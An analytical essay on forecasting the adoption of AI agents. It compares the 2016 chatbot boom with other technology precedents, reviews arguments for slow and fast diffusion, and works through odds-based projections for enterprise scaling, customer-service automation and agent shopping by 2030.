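| Measure | Current level | Trend | Quality of evidence |
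|---|---|---|---|
| Availability, large organisations | 40% scaling agents in at least one function | Up from 27% in a year | Medium: clear definition, but volunteers answered |
| Availability, smaller organisations | 22% scaling agents | Flat | Medium |
| Availability of coding agents | 31% of large organisations scaling them | Unknown, but spending suggests fast growth | Medium |
| Availability of any AI, all US firms | 17% to 20% | Rising slowly | High, but not specific to agents |
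| Use by workers | 41% use generative AI for work, 12% daily (November 2025) | Up by about a third in a year | High for generative AI, none for agents |
| Use by customers | 7% used a company chatbot for their latest service problem; agents place under 1% of online orders | Chatbots flat, orders rising very fast | Medium for chatbots, low for orders |
| Automation rate | No general figure; 46% on two-to-four-hour research tasks at OpenAI | Probably rising | Low outside AI companies |
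| Retention of customers | About 900% net revenue retention at Anthropic | Unknown | High for spending, low for the number of customers who stay |
| Retention of deployed agents | No independent figure | Unknown | Very low |
| Return | 37% report some effect of AI on earnings; 24% of service leaders can show positive returns | The 37% is flat | Low to medium: managers' own estimates, for all AI |
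| Spending | $17 billion in a quarter at Anthropic | Up 47% in a quarter, after 144% | High for revenue, low as a measure of agent use |

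## Weighing the bot wave against other precedents

Current adoption levels do not show how fast agents will spread, so forecasters often judge speed from precedents. The bot wave is only one precedent, and people usually cite it because it failed.

### Reference classes and structured analogies

In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people predict how a project will go from its particular details and neglect how similar projects turned out. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed their remedy into a procedure called reference class forecasting. A forecaster collects comparable past cases, measures how widely their outcomes varied, and decides where the new case belongs in that range. In Flyvbjerg's data, rail projects cost about 45% more than planned on average. A planner would therefore add about that much to the estimate for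 a new line before considering its particular features.

The correction can be large. Kahneman's team expected to finish a proposal for a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months. He then asked a member with long experience of such work to recall comparable teams. About 40% had given up, and none of the others had finished in under seven years; Kahneman's team took eight years. The story appears in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004), a working paper whose final version is Green and Armstrong (2007).

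There are fewer comparable technologies than railway lines, so forecasters usually rely on a few analogies. Green and Armstrong tested a way to use analogies more carefully. They sent experts short descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over water, each with three to six possible outcomes. Some experts picked an outcome. Others listed similar past cases, rated each from 0 to 10 for similarity, and matched its result to one of the possible outcomes. The researchers then used the outcome matched to the highest-rated case as the forecast, whatever the expert expected.

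| Basis of the forecast | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all | 46% |
| One analogy | 38% |
| Two or more analogies | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Using one analogy was therefore only 10 percentage points better than guessing. Some of the gain from a second may not be due to the analogy itself, because experts who could think of several cases may also have understood the conflicts better. The 60% figure is based on only 23 forecasts. In the only one of the eight cases about adopting a technology, a manufacturer had to decide whether to invest in an expensive new one, and analogies did barely better than unaided judgment (38% versus 36%).

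The rule also beat the experts' own use of their analogies. Experts made 22 predictions that contradicted the analogies they had listed. Of these, 25% were right, while the rule would have scored 45%. Taking a vote across all of an expert's analogies was less accurate than using only the closest one (40% versus 46%), so it seems best to think of several precedents and give the most similar one the most weight. Even so, forecasts from analogies can do much worse than guessing, as in the takeover case, where they were right 8% of the time and guessing would have scored 25%.

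INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes a related study in which experts were right in 28% of the 68 forecasts they felt sure of and 41% of the 35 they did not. The difference is within the margin of error, but the result gives no reason to prefer an analyst who sounds certain.

### Why the bot wave counts as about one case

Someone looking for a cautionary tale will find one whether half of all promising technologies fail or only a tenth do, so we learn almost nothing about the failure rate from the fact that they found the bot wave. The same applies when an optimist picks the smartphone as a precedent.

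The number of missed bot forecasts adds little, because they failed for shared reasons. They depended on the same weak software and the same few platforms, and most came from one firm. If the outcomes of n forecasts have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Of the twelve forecasts scored earlier, nine were wrong or probably wrong. If the correlation between those nine (ρ) is 0.8, which is an invented value, they provide as much evidence as 1.2 independent cases.

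Suppose a forecaster gives a heavily promoted technology even odds of meeting its forecasts, and holds that view about as firmly as if it rested on one success and one failure. Counting the nine misses as 1.2 failures lowers the chance from 50% to 31% (1 / 3.2). Counting them as nine separate failures would lower it to 9% (1 / 11), which is far too pessimistic. Even 31% is probably too low, because it ignores that people chose the case for its outcome.

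### Six technologies with dated forecasts

A fairer comparison selects precedents by criteria that do not depend on whether they succeeded. Each technology in the table let people or companies use software for something they had done another way. For each, a named forecaster published a numerical prediction with a deadline that has passed or is weeks away.

Cloud computing means renting computing power and software over the internet. Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that repeats an office worker's clicks and keystrokes in existing programs. The forecast for voice assistants comes from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu.

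| Technology | Forecast | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone apps | Gartner, 2010: 21.6 billion downloads in 2013 | 102 billion | Two years early |
| Cloud computing | Gartner, 2009: $150 billion in revenue in 2013 | $131 billion | About a year |
| Cloud computing | Gartner, 2010: 20% of businesses own no IT equipment by 2012 | No sign of it | Never met |
| RPA | Forrester, 2017: $2.9 billion in revenue in 2021 | $2.4 billion | About a year |
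| Voice assistants | Ng, 2014: half of searches by speech or image within five years | People still typed most searches in 2019 | Missed |
| Messaging bots | Gartner, 2018: AI handles 20% of service interactions by 2020 | 1.6% in 2022 | Still unmet |
| General assistants | Zuckerberg, January 2025: one assistant reaches a billion people that year | Meta AI had a billion monthly users by May | None |
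| General assistants | Gartner, 2024: search engine volume falls 25% by 2026 | Google reported more searches in 2025 | Probably missed |

Four of the six technologies met at least one forecast within about a year of its deadline. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 30% to 90%. All six are famous, and adding two forgotten failures would lower the observed rate from two-thirds to half. Gartner supplied several of the outcomes as well as the forecasts. Zuckerberg's forecast was unusually safe because Meta could put its assistant in front of WhatsApp and Instagram users at any time.

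The four forecasts of a total, such as downloads or revenue, came true early, on time or about a year late. The four that required an older way of doing things to lose share all missed or probably missed. This pattern emerged only after the table was complete, so it is a guess to test on other cases. A plausible reason for it is that people must give up what they already do for a new method's share to grow, whereas new activity can raise a total. A forecast that agents will handle half of all service contacts is a forecast of share.

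Another well-known forecast, not included in the table, also fits. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. By 2025, Prospect reports, the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. This is only one hospital, but AI spread there without replacing its radiologists.

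RPA is the closest of the six precedents to agents that do office work, and companies used it less extensively than its revenue suggested. In a 2017 Deloitte survey, 53% of organisations had started using RPA, but only 3% had 50 or more software robots. Voice assistants also spread widely without deep use. Amazon's Alexa, the most prominent, led to large losses and layoffs, although Grudin thinks the companies behind such assistants gained brand awareness and loyalty.

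### General assistants since November 2022

ChatGPT's success is the strongest precedent against expecting agents to repeat the bot wave. By 2018, many people in the industry had given up on chatting with software. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 with much the same interface, a text box, and more than a billion people now use AI.

A careful forecaster using a reference class would have missed ChatGPT's success. Developers had built hundreds of open-ended conversational agents since the 1960s, and according to Grudin none was a strong commercial success. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success by adding one success and one failure to the record. For 300 failures and no successes, it gives the next attempt a 0.3% chance (1 / 302). This estimate assumes that ChatGPT belonged to the same class as the earlier agents, but a much better language model had made it a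 different kind of product.

People disagree about how fast ChatGPT's rise was. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, faster than Facebook or Netflix. A social network is of little use until friends join it, and Netflix required a subscription, so both were bound to start more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor added that ChatGPT had apparently only doubled its users in the following year, after the curious early adopters had tried it.

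That slowdown did not last. OpenAI reported 200 million weekly users in August 2024 and 800 million in October 2025.

The newsletter is stronger on the gap between availability and use. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing such a model automatically, so a product change can sometimes narrow the gap at once, without users having to learn anything.

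General assistants are weaker evidence about agents that companies deploy for their customers. Customers' use of company chatbots stayed flat even though companies could build them on models similar to those behind general assistants.

### Whether technologies follow the hype cycle

Gartner's hype cycle is a popular way to turn such histories into a forecast. In this model, expectations for a technology rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and recover to a plateau as people find practical uses. The curve alone can't establish whether agents are at the peak, as a pessimist might argue, or are the recovery from a trough in the years after 2017, as an optimist might.

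The evidence that technologies follow Gartner's hype cycle is weak. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the cycle in Gartner's technology databases and found "incongruences". They proposed looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of a technology's life cycle, without necessarily keeping Gartner's version. In 2024 The Economist estimated that only about a fifth of technologies went through the full cycle to wide adoption, and that roughly six in ten of those that fell into the trough of disillusionment never recovered.

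Those figures undermine the claim that a trough is a normal stage on the way to success, and they don't support the prediction that agents must soon enter one. The curve also describes expectations, which can fall while adoption grows, as happened with the bots on Messenger.

### Sensation, plateau and missing revenue

Grudin finds a different pattern in Eliza (a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist), Apple's Siri and Facebook's M. Each of these conversational agents caused a sensation, then failed to meet the expectations it had raised. The commercial ones also did not bring in the revenue companies had hoped for. In March 2023 he listed the obstacles language models would have to overcome to avoid the same result, though he thought events were moving too fast to predict.

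AI agents' abilities have not plateaued so far. Siri's levelled off within a few years, but four years after ChatGPT's release, the length of the software tasks that agents can complete was still doubling every few months.

Events have contradicted Grudin most clearly on revenue. He saw "little evidence yet of profiting from online conversation" and thought Microsoft and Google might give their models away. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive told Patel that the company's revenue had grown from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. The last figure must be an annualised rate, since Anthropic took in only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of that year.

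Amodei guessed that the tenfold annual growth would slow somewhat in 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, about seven times the rate at the end of 2025. At tenfold annual growth, the rate would have risen only fourfold by the middle of that quarter, so revenue was ahead of the old trend. But growth had slowed to 47% a quarter, which would mean a rise of less than fivefold over a year.

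Grudin's comparison of toolmakers with gold-rush shopkeepers may still hold. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from coding agents and from companies that build products on its models. The suppliers are earning far more than they did in 2017, but most of their customers cannot yet show a return.

He also thought that models would struggle to learn about individual users, who would have to describe themselves in every conversation. He suspected that people left Microsoft's Zo partly because it kept no memory of them overnight. In 2024, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that carries over between conversations, so this is now less of a problem. His warning that users would have to learn where a model tends to make things up still holds.

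Grudin's list also has a selection problem, because it consists of sensations that disappointed. He mentions search engines only in passing, noting that nobody saw how to make money from them until Google did.

### The case for slow diffusion

The best-known argument that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, and they divide progress into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns them into products, adoption is the decision to use those products, and diffusion is the slower change in organisations, laws and habits that makes them productive. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a better model speeds up the first stage without necessarily affecting the last.

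In his lecture slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as his main precedent to show why organisations must change. Early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the belts and shafts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work. Motors supplied under 5% of the power in American factories in 1899 and about half by 1920.

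Faster models may make little difference to how long adoption takes. Suppose a technology needs one year of product development, two years for users to learn it and five years for organisations to adapt, or eight years in all. If AI makes product development ten times as fast, the total falls only to 7.1 years. If it also halves the time organisations need, the total falls to 4.6 years. In this example, the total depends mostly on whether AI can help organisations adapt faster.

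Surveys of use give the argument some support. Narayanan's slides report that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They estimate that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that the technology saved about a quarter of those hours. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of Americans used it by May 2026. If the two surveys are comparable and each user's hours stayed the same, the share of working hours would have risen only to between 0.8% and 5.4%.

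Use inside companies is narrow too. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of American firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions. But it also found adoption of 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, about three years after ChatGPT appeared. Electric motors took around two decades to reach a similar share of factory power. The comparison makes AI's spread look faster than it was, because a firm counts as an adopter once it uses AI for a single function, but it is still hard to call those firms slow adopters.

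The essay is less useful for forecasting agents than its fame suggests. Its prediction concerns the transformation of the economy, so agents could spread through most companies by 2030 without contradicting it. Narayanan and Kapoor call their core thesis a very weak claim. They also say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of it, which makes it hard to test. Narayanan (2026) defends the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?*, but makes an explicit exception for discontinuities, such as AI that improves itself. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expected people and organisations to limit the pace more than AI's capabilities do, and announced a research group to measure this.

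### The case for fast diffusion

Amodei accepts that diffusion takes time but expects it to be much faster than for any earlier technology. A developer can start using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without help. A large company has to involve its lawyers, change security permissions and rewrite old software, so it adopts the product months after a startup does. Amodei points out that the model can do some of that rewriting itself, which would shorten the last stage in the example above. He sells the product, but his company's revenue is good evidence that some large buyers have moved quickly.

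Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, goes further. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he dismisses slow diffusion as "cope", an excuse for models that still lack the skills most jobs require. He argues that an AI with human abilities would be easier to take on than a new employee. It could read a company's messages and files within minutes and share what it learned with every other copy. An employer who had tested one copy would also know what the next would be like, which is never true of job applicants. Patel cites the writer Steven Byrnes, who notes that skilled immigrants fit into an economy immediately.

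Patel's argument does not imply that agents will spread quickly now, since he expected AI with those abilities to take another decade or two, largely because models cannot yet learn on the job as people do. He also proposed measuring progress by revenue, because companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI that could do most knowledge work. By that measure, models have advanced quickly but have a long way to go. Anthropic's revenue of $68 billion a year is about 0.14% of the $50 trillion that Patel says people earn in wages.

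The comparison with a new employee also leaves out that employers can hold a person responsible for a mistake and that other companies will deal with that person. Amazon, for example, sells to human shoppers but turns their agents away. Electrification suggests that companies could also give agents existing jobs quickly and still wait years for large gains. The first electric motors were easy to install because they took the steam engine's place, and for that reason they changed little.

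Patel and Narayanan explain today's low use differently, and their explanations lead to different predictions for some tasks. If missing skills are the main limit, agents should spread quickly wherever they work well, as they have in programming. If people and organisations are the main limit, use should stay low even for tasks that software has long been able to do. Parcel tracking and radiology fit this second prediction. Narayanan writes in his slides that radiologists remain in demand although nobody has identified a skill at which they outperform AI. Neither explanation covers all the cases, so a forecaster who applies either one to every kind of agent will probably be wrong about some.

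Early verdicts on either side can also go out of date quickly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year. Newport concluded in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that they had not. By mid-2026, 40% of large organisations were scaling agents in at least one function, so Altman's forecast may have been wrong only about the timing.

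### Choosing the closest precedent

Green and Armstrong's rule bases the forecast on the outcome of the most similar past case, and for agents that case depends on the deployment. An agent that a company offers its customers most resembles the messaging bots and their successors, which most companies acquired and few customers used. An agent that processes invoices in existing office software resembles RPA, where spending arrived a year late and few companies got beyond small projects. An agent that people choose and use every day is closest to ChatGPT. The bot wave therefore deserves a good deal of weight in a forecast about customer service, but very little in one about programmers' use of agents.

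## Adjusting a forecast of agent adoption

A forecaster has to find the current level of adoption on the forecast's own measure, and work out how fast it would need to grow to reach the forecast level by the deadline, before deciding how much a precedent such as the 2016 chatbot boom should change the number. The adjustment ranges from almost nothing, for forecasts about which companies will have agents, to a large cut, for forecasts about customer service.

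### Forecasts made since 2024

Gartner again supplies most of the widely quoted forecasts. In March 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted the share of customer service work that agents would take over. In June, Gartner (2025) made predictions about cancelled projects, business software and decisions at work, and in August Gartner (2025) made a bolder prediction about software. Bain's *2030 Forecast* (2025) and Morgan Stanley Research's *Here Come the Shopping Bots* (2025), both from December 2025, are widely cited forecasts for agentic commerce.

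| Source | Wording | Measure | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, March 2025 | Agents will "autonomously resolve 80% of common customer service issues without human intervention" | Automated share, common issues only | 2029 |
| Gartner, June 2025 | "Over 40%" of agentic AI projects "will be canceled" | Retention, but of projects | End of 2027 |
| Gartner, June 2025 | "33% of enterprise software applications will include agentic AI" | Availability | 2028 |
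| Gartner, June 2025 | "at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions will be made autonomously" | Automated share | 2028 |
| Gartner, August 2025 | 40% of enterprise applications "will be integrated with task-specific AI agents" | Availability | End of 2026 |
| Bain, December 2025 | Agentic commerce will be "roughly 15% to 25% of overall e-commerce" in the United States | Use, including sales that agents only influence | 2030 |
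| Morgan Stanley, December 2025 | "a likely 10% share of online retail" in the United States, or 20% in an optimistic case | Use | 2030 |

The two forecasts about business software are hard to reconcile. In June Gartner expected a third of applications to include agents by 2028, and two months later it expected 40% to have them by the end of 2026. Either its view changed sharply over the summer or "task-specific agents", the term in the August forecast, is a looser category than "agentic AI", the term in the June one. The August release also gives the figure once as "up to 40%", which any lower number would satisfy.

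No obvious public count would settle the August forecast, and the result would depend on which products are counted as agents. Gartner accuses software companies of "agent washing", or renaming chatbots and other old products as agents, and estimates that only about 130 of thousands of vendors sell real ones. A survey that accepts the vendors' labels will probably find that the forecast came true, but a test of the products might not.

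Companies could cancel as many agent projects as Gartner forecasts without adoption collapsing again. Gartner described most of the projects as early experiments and gave no figure for how often companies cancel other software projects. If every company started two agent projects and each had an independent 40% chance of cancellation, 16% of companies would lose both and 84% would still have an agent.

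The forecast about decisions at work is much harder to meet. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, the average business function has agents at scale in 7.6% of organisations (84% spread over 11 functions). If every function involved the same number of decisions, and agents made all of them where they were deployed at scale and none elsewhere, agents would make 7.6% of decisions. Even if that coverage doubled by 2028, agents would have to make nearly all the decisions in the functions they reached to meet the 15% forecast. The organisations that scale agents are larger than average, which raises the true share somewhat. Gartner doesn't define a decision, though, and if sorting an email counts as one, 15% is much easier to reach.

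### Bottlenecks in four fields

In the table below, the first word in each cell rates how strongly a bottleneck limited adoption in 2016, and the second rates how strongly it limits adoption now. "Untested" means software never got far enough for the bottleneck to matter. The ratings are judgments, and a forecaster who knows a field better should change them.

| Bottleneck | Coding | Customer service | Shopping | Office work |
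|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Strong → weak | Strong → weak | Strong → medium | Strong → medium |
| Reliability | Untested → medium | Strong → medium | Strong → medium | Medium → strong |
| Trust | Untested → weak | Strong → strong | Medium → strong | Untested → medium |
| Integration | Untested → weak | Strong → medium | Strong → strong | Strong → strong |
| Cost | Untested → medium | Medium → medium | Medium → medium | Medium → medium |

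The bots of 2016 could not program, so forecasters can learn almost nothing about coding agents from that boom. Agents can now program, but about one in ten respondents in Tinkoff and colleagues' study said cost had constrained their organisation's use of coding agents.

Shopping agents still have a capability problem. Wahba writes that many of the 22 agents Visa tested misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask a useful question, such as whether a television had to work for games. Integration is a stronger limit on adoption because the largest American online retailer blocks outside agents.

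Agents doing office work need access to a company's records, which are often disorganised. Gartner (2025) surveyed leaders who manage marketing software, 81% of whom were piloting agents or already using them. Half said their organisation lacked the technical systems and data that agents require. Of those with agents in pilots or production, 45% said that vendors' agents had fallen short of the promised business results. The survey is a year old and models have improved since, but even a better model can clean up a customer database only if someone assigns it the task and gives it the necessary permissions.

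Better models quickly loosen the limits in the first two rows, so forecasts for coding should follow model progress closely. Forecasts for shopping and customer service should depend more on who grants access and what customers are used to.

### Example 1: large organisations that scale agents

McKinsey found that 40% of large organisations were scaling agents in 2026, up from 27% the year before. The simplest projection adds 13 points a year, but it passes 100% within five years. Forecasters avoid this by working with odds, the share that has adopted divided by the share that has not. The odds rose from 0.37 (27/73) to 0.67 (40/60), or by a factor of 1.8. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, rose by:

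ln(0.40 / 0.60) − ln(0.27 / 0.73) = 0.59

Adding 0.59 for each later year and converting back to percentages gives 55% in 2027 and 68% in 2028. The result is an S-shaped curve, which many technologies have followed, but two surveys aren't enough to show whether agent adoption is following one. The next table repeats the projection with other growth rates. Its second and third rows use the ends of the 95% margin of error, assuming the 2025 sample was as large as the 2026 one and both were random.

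| Yearly rise in log-odds | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59, as in the past year | 55% | 68% |
| 0.35, low end of the margin | 49% | 57% |
| 0.83, high end of the margin | 60% | 78% |
| 0.06, as among smaller organisations | 41% | 43% |

The last row shows how easily the projection could be wrong. Smaller organisations could buy the same models, yet the share of them scaling agents rose only from 21% to 22%. If growth among large organisations slows to that pace once the keenest have scaled agents, their share will still be near 40% in 2028.

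In 2026, 73% of large organisations were at least experimenting with agents, including 40% that were scaling them. If the share with no agents keeps falling by 3 points a year, 79% will have tried them by 2028. For the share scaling agents to reach 68%, about 86% of those that had tried them would have to be scaling, up from 55% in 2026 (40/73). That leaves little room for failed trials. If 40% of the organisations now piloting or experimenting give up, the others succeed, and nobody else starts or stops, the share scaling agents reaches 60% (40 + 0.6 × 33). Applying Gartner's cancellation forecast to organisations is cautious, because the forecast concerns projects, and an organisation can cancel one and scale another.

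A reasonable estimate for 2028 is therefore about 60%, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 45% and 75%. None of the reduction from 68% comes from the bot wave. One of the two main forecasts of bot availability was too low and the other was somewhat too high, so they give no reason to lower a forecast of the same kind.

The chatbot record is more informative about what happens after an organisation counts as scaling, since many companies that had chatbots automated few contacts. The 60% is therefore a poor substitute for an estimate of how much work agents will do in 2028.

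### Example 2: issues resolved in customer service

Gartner's forecast for 2029 depends on two rates:

share resolved = share of contacts that reach an agent × share of those the agent resolves

An overall share of 80% requires at least 80% of contacts to reach an AI agent and the agent to resolve at least 80% of those, because neither rate can exceed 100%. If the two rates are equal, each must be about 89%. The present overall share is only about 3.5%, assuming company chatbots resolve half of the 7% of contacts that reach them. To reach 80% by 2029, the odds would have to grow 4.8-fold a year, compared with 1.8-fold for large organisations scaling agents.

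Gartner's forecast that agents will resolve 80% of customer service issues is less extreme than it looks because it covers only common issues. Gartner also expects the automation to cut operating costs by 30%. If an agent costs a tenth as much as an employee, and costs rise and fall with the work, common issues must account for about 42% of costs (0.30 / (0.80 × 0.90)), and agents would do about a third of the work (0.80 × 0.42). Their share of employees' work would be higher if offices and software make up much of the budget, but a headline that agents will handle 80% of customer service would still clearly exaggerate the forecast.

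Gartner (2025) predicts that no Fortune 500 company will have fully eliminated human customer service by 2028. This is compatible with almost any level of automation, since a company with a single human representative would not have eliminated it.

#### When every contact goes to an agent first

A company can raise the first rate to nearly 100% by having an agent answer every call and chat and pass on only what it cannot resolve. Customers' preferences would then have much less effect on how often agents are used, as when GPT-5 began choosing "thinking" models for ChatGPT's users. This is the main reason not to extend the flat 7% to 2029.

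The agent would also receive harder cases. The 7% who choose a chatbot today probably have simpler problems than those who phone, and Gartner (2025) notes that self-service already resolves many simple cases, leaving more complex ones for employees. If an agent resolved half the contacts from the 7% and 30% of all others, it would resolve 31% of all contacts (0.07 × 0.50 + 0.93 × 0.30). That is about nine times the 3.5% it would resolve if it handled only the 7%, and the whole increase would come from routing more contacts to it.

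It might not pay, however. With the invented costs used in the earlier formula, 31% is enough to break even if handing over a conversation adds 20% to an employee's work, but not if it adds 40%. Self-service results are another reason for caution, since in Gartner's 2023 survey self-service fully resolved only about one in five of the issues it reached.

The following scenarios cover all service contacts, not just common issues. The rates are guesses. In the second scenario, a third of contacts go to an AI agent automatically, and 10% of the remaining customers choose one. The third scenario assumes much better software, because few companies would route every contact to an agent that usually failed.

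| Scenario for 2029 | Reach an agent | Resolved once there | Resolved overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers choose, as most do now | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| A third of contacts go to an agent first | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Nearly all contacts go to an agent first | 90% | 65% | 59% |

Without the record of the bot wave, the three scenarios might seem equally likely, which gives an average of 28%. That record makes the first more likely, because forecasts of automated service were several times too high in this closest precedent, and much better models have not raised use so far. With weights of 45%, 40% and 15%, the average falls to about 20%. A sensible 80% range is 5% to 55%.

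The figures would be higher for common issues alone. But only the third scenario could reach the 80% that Gartner forecasts, and it would need a resolution rate of about 89% on those issues. If the third scenario has a one-in-three chance of reaching that rate, the forecast has about a 5% chance of coming true.

#### Customers who send their own agents

All three scenarios could be wrong if customers start using AI agents to contact companies for them. Gartner predicts in *Customer Service Leaders Should Strategically Integrate Agentic AI to Enhance Efficiency* (2025) that these "machine customers" will start half of all service requests by 2030. When an agent requests a refund for someone, that person's dislike of chatbots doesn't matter, so the company's own agent could handle every such request.

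The automated share could then rise without reducing employees' work. Suppose employees handle all 100 requests that people make each month, and software resolves another 100 that assistants start making. The automated share goes from zero to 50%, but employees have as much work as before. Gartner expects requests from assistants to increase total volumes. A forecast about jobs or savings should therefore count the contacts that still reach an employee, not only the automated share.

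### Example 3: purchases by shopping agents

*More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts agents' share of orders at about one in 6,150, or 0.016%. Figures from Stripe support that order of magnitude. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, which is 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments it recorded over the same days a year earlier. The average agent order on Forter's network was 2.2 times as large as a direct one, and at that ratio 0.05% of the value is roughly one order in 4,450. Stripe's total payments have presumably grown since 2025, which would lower the agents' share and bring the two estimates closer together.

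To get from one order in 6,150 to 15% of orders in four years, the share must grow each year by a factor of:

(0.15 × 6,150)^(1/4) = 5.5

The forecasts for 2030 measure dollars rather than orders, which makes them a little easier to reach. Agent orders are 2.2 times the usual size, so agents already account for about 0.036% of value. That share would have to multiply by 4.5 each year to reach the bottom of Bain's range and by 4.1 to reach Morgan Stanley's 10%.

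#### The starting level depends on the definition

Bain counts purchases that agents "initiated, influenced, or completed", including those involving a retailer's own agent, but not shopping that uses AI only for search or discovery. A few lines later it predicts that AI will be "completing up to a quarter of transactions", a far stronger claim. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, notes that Salesforce credited AI and agents with influencing about 20% of online holiday sales worldwide in 2025, or $262 billion. By a definition that loose, the share has already exceeded 15%.

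Morgan Stanley estimated from a survey that 23% of Americans had bought something through AI in the previous month. If each had placed one order in five that way, agents' share of orders would have been 4.6%, nearly 300 times the level measured a year later. Most of those respondents must have asked an AI for advice and then bought the product themselves.

Even sales in which an assistant provides a link and a person does the buying were rare until recently. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* analysed a year of data from 973 online shops and found just over 50,000 purchases by people who had arrived from ChatGPT, compared with 164 million from traditional channels, or about one for every 3,300.

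#### How long the growth can last

Agents' share of online spending needs to grow about 415-fold to reach Bain's 15%. Growth on that scale has happened before, as Anthropic's revenue rose about 680-fold from 2023 to the annual rate it reached in the third quarter of 2026. But the 197-fold rise in agent orders on Forter's network started from almost nothing, and growth rates normally fall as the base gets bigger. Visits to American shopping sites from AI assistants, a more established measure, rose 393%, to 4.9 times their earlier level, in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to Emarketer research that Wahba cites. Agent purchases would have to nearly match that growth four years in a row to reach 15%.

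Today's bottlenecks also put a rough ceiling on agents' share of sales. About 60% of sales happen outside Amazon, 44% of consumers would let an agent start a purchase, and 57% of Visa's test trips went well. Multiplying these figures gives a ceiling of 15%, which agents would reach only if every willing person used them for every purchase. The ceiling would rise to 26% if agents always chose well, or to 25% if they had access to Amazon. Bain's range is therefore possible for completed purchases, but only if at least one of these limits loosens a great deal.

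The next table shows three invented paths for the factor by which agents' share of spending grows each year.

| Path | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Share of spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1% |
| Middle | 8 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 5% |
| Fast | 15 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 20% |

The most relevant lesson from messaging bots is that many people try a new way of shopping and then drop it. Over the Black Friday weekend, 41% of buyers were first-time buyers. If half of them never return, and they spent as much as the others, the starting level falls by a fifth and the middle path ends at about 4% instead of 5%. If this happens every year and the path doesn't already include that loss, it ends at 2%. Landymore reports that Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, told The New York Times that users "seem to be coming back". Stripe profits from such purchases, but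 it is one of the few companies with data on whether buyers return.

It seems fair to estimate that agents will complete purchases worth 4% of American online spending in 2030, with an 80% range from 0.5% to 15%. On Bain's broader definition, the share is more likely than not to reach 15%.

Both forecasters may also be wrong about what people will buy through agents. Bain expects people to use agents for simple requests, such as the cheapest pack of batteries, before clothes and travel, and Morgan Stanley expects groceries to lead. So far, agents have handled larger purchases. Only 26% of agent orders on Forter's network were for less than $50, and the average travel order was $509. Early users may be unusual, but current growth does not confirm a forecast that relies on groceries.

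### Indicators to watch

The thresholds below are judgments, except those in the first row, which come from the margin of error in the first example.

| Indicator | When | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large organisations scaling agents, in McKinsey's survey | Mid-2027 | Above 60% | Below 49% |
| Large organisations with no agents | Mid-2027 | Below 20% | Still about 27% |
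| Customers using a company chatbot, in Gartner's survey | When Gartner repeats it | Above 10% | 7% or less |
| Companies that send every contact to an agent first | Any time | Large firms do it for a year and keep it | Firms restore direct lines to employees |
| Agent orders after the holidays | February 2027 | Above November's level | Less than half of November's level |
| Amazon's policy on outside agents | A court ruling or a deal | Amazon admits a major agent | Other large retailers follow its block |

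Partnership announcements deserve less attention because they can widen availability without showing that anyone buys. For example, Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Gap made its products available to buy inside Gemini, while other retailers handled checkout themselves.

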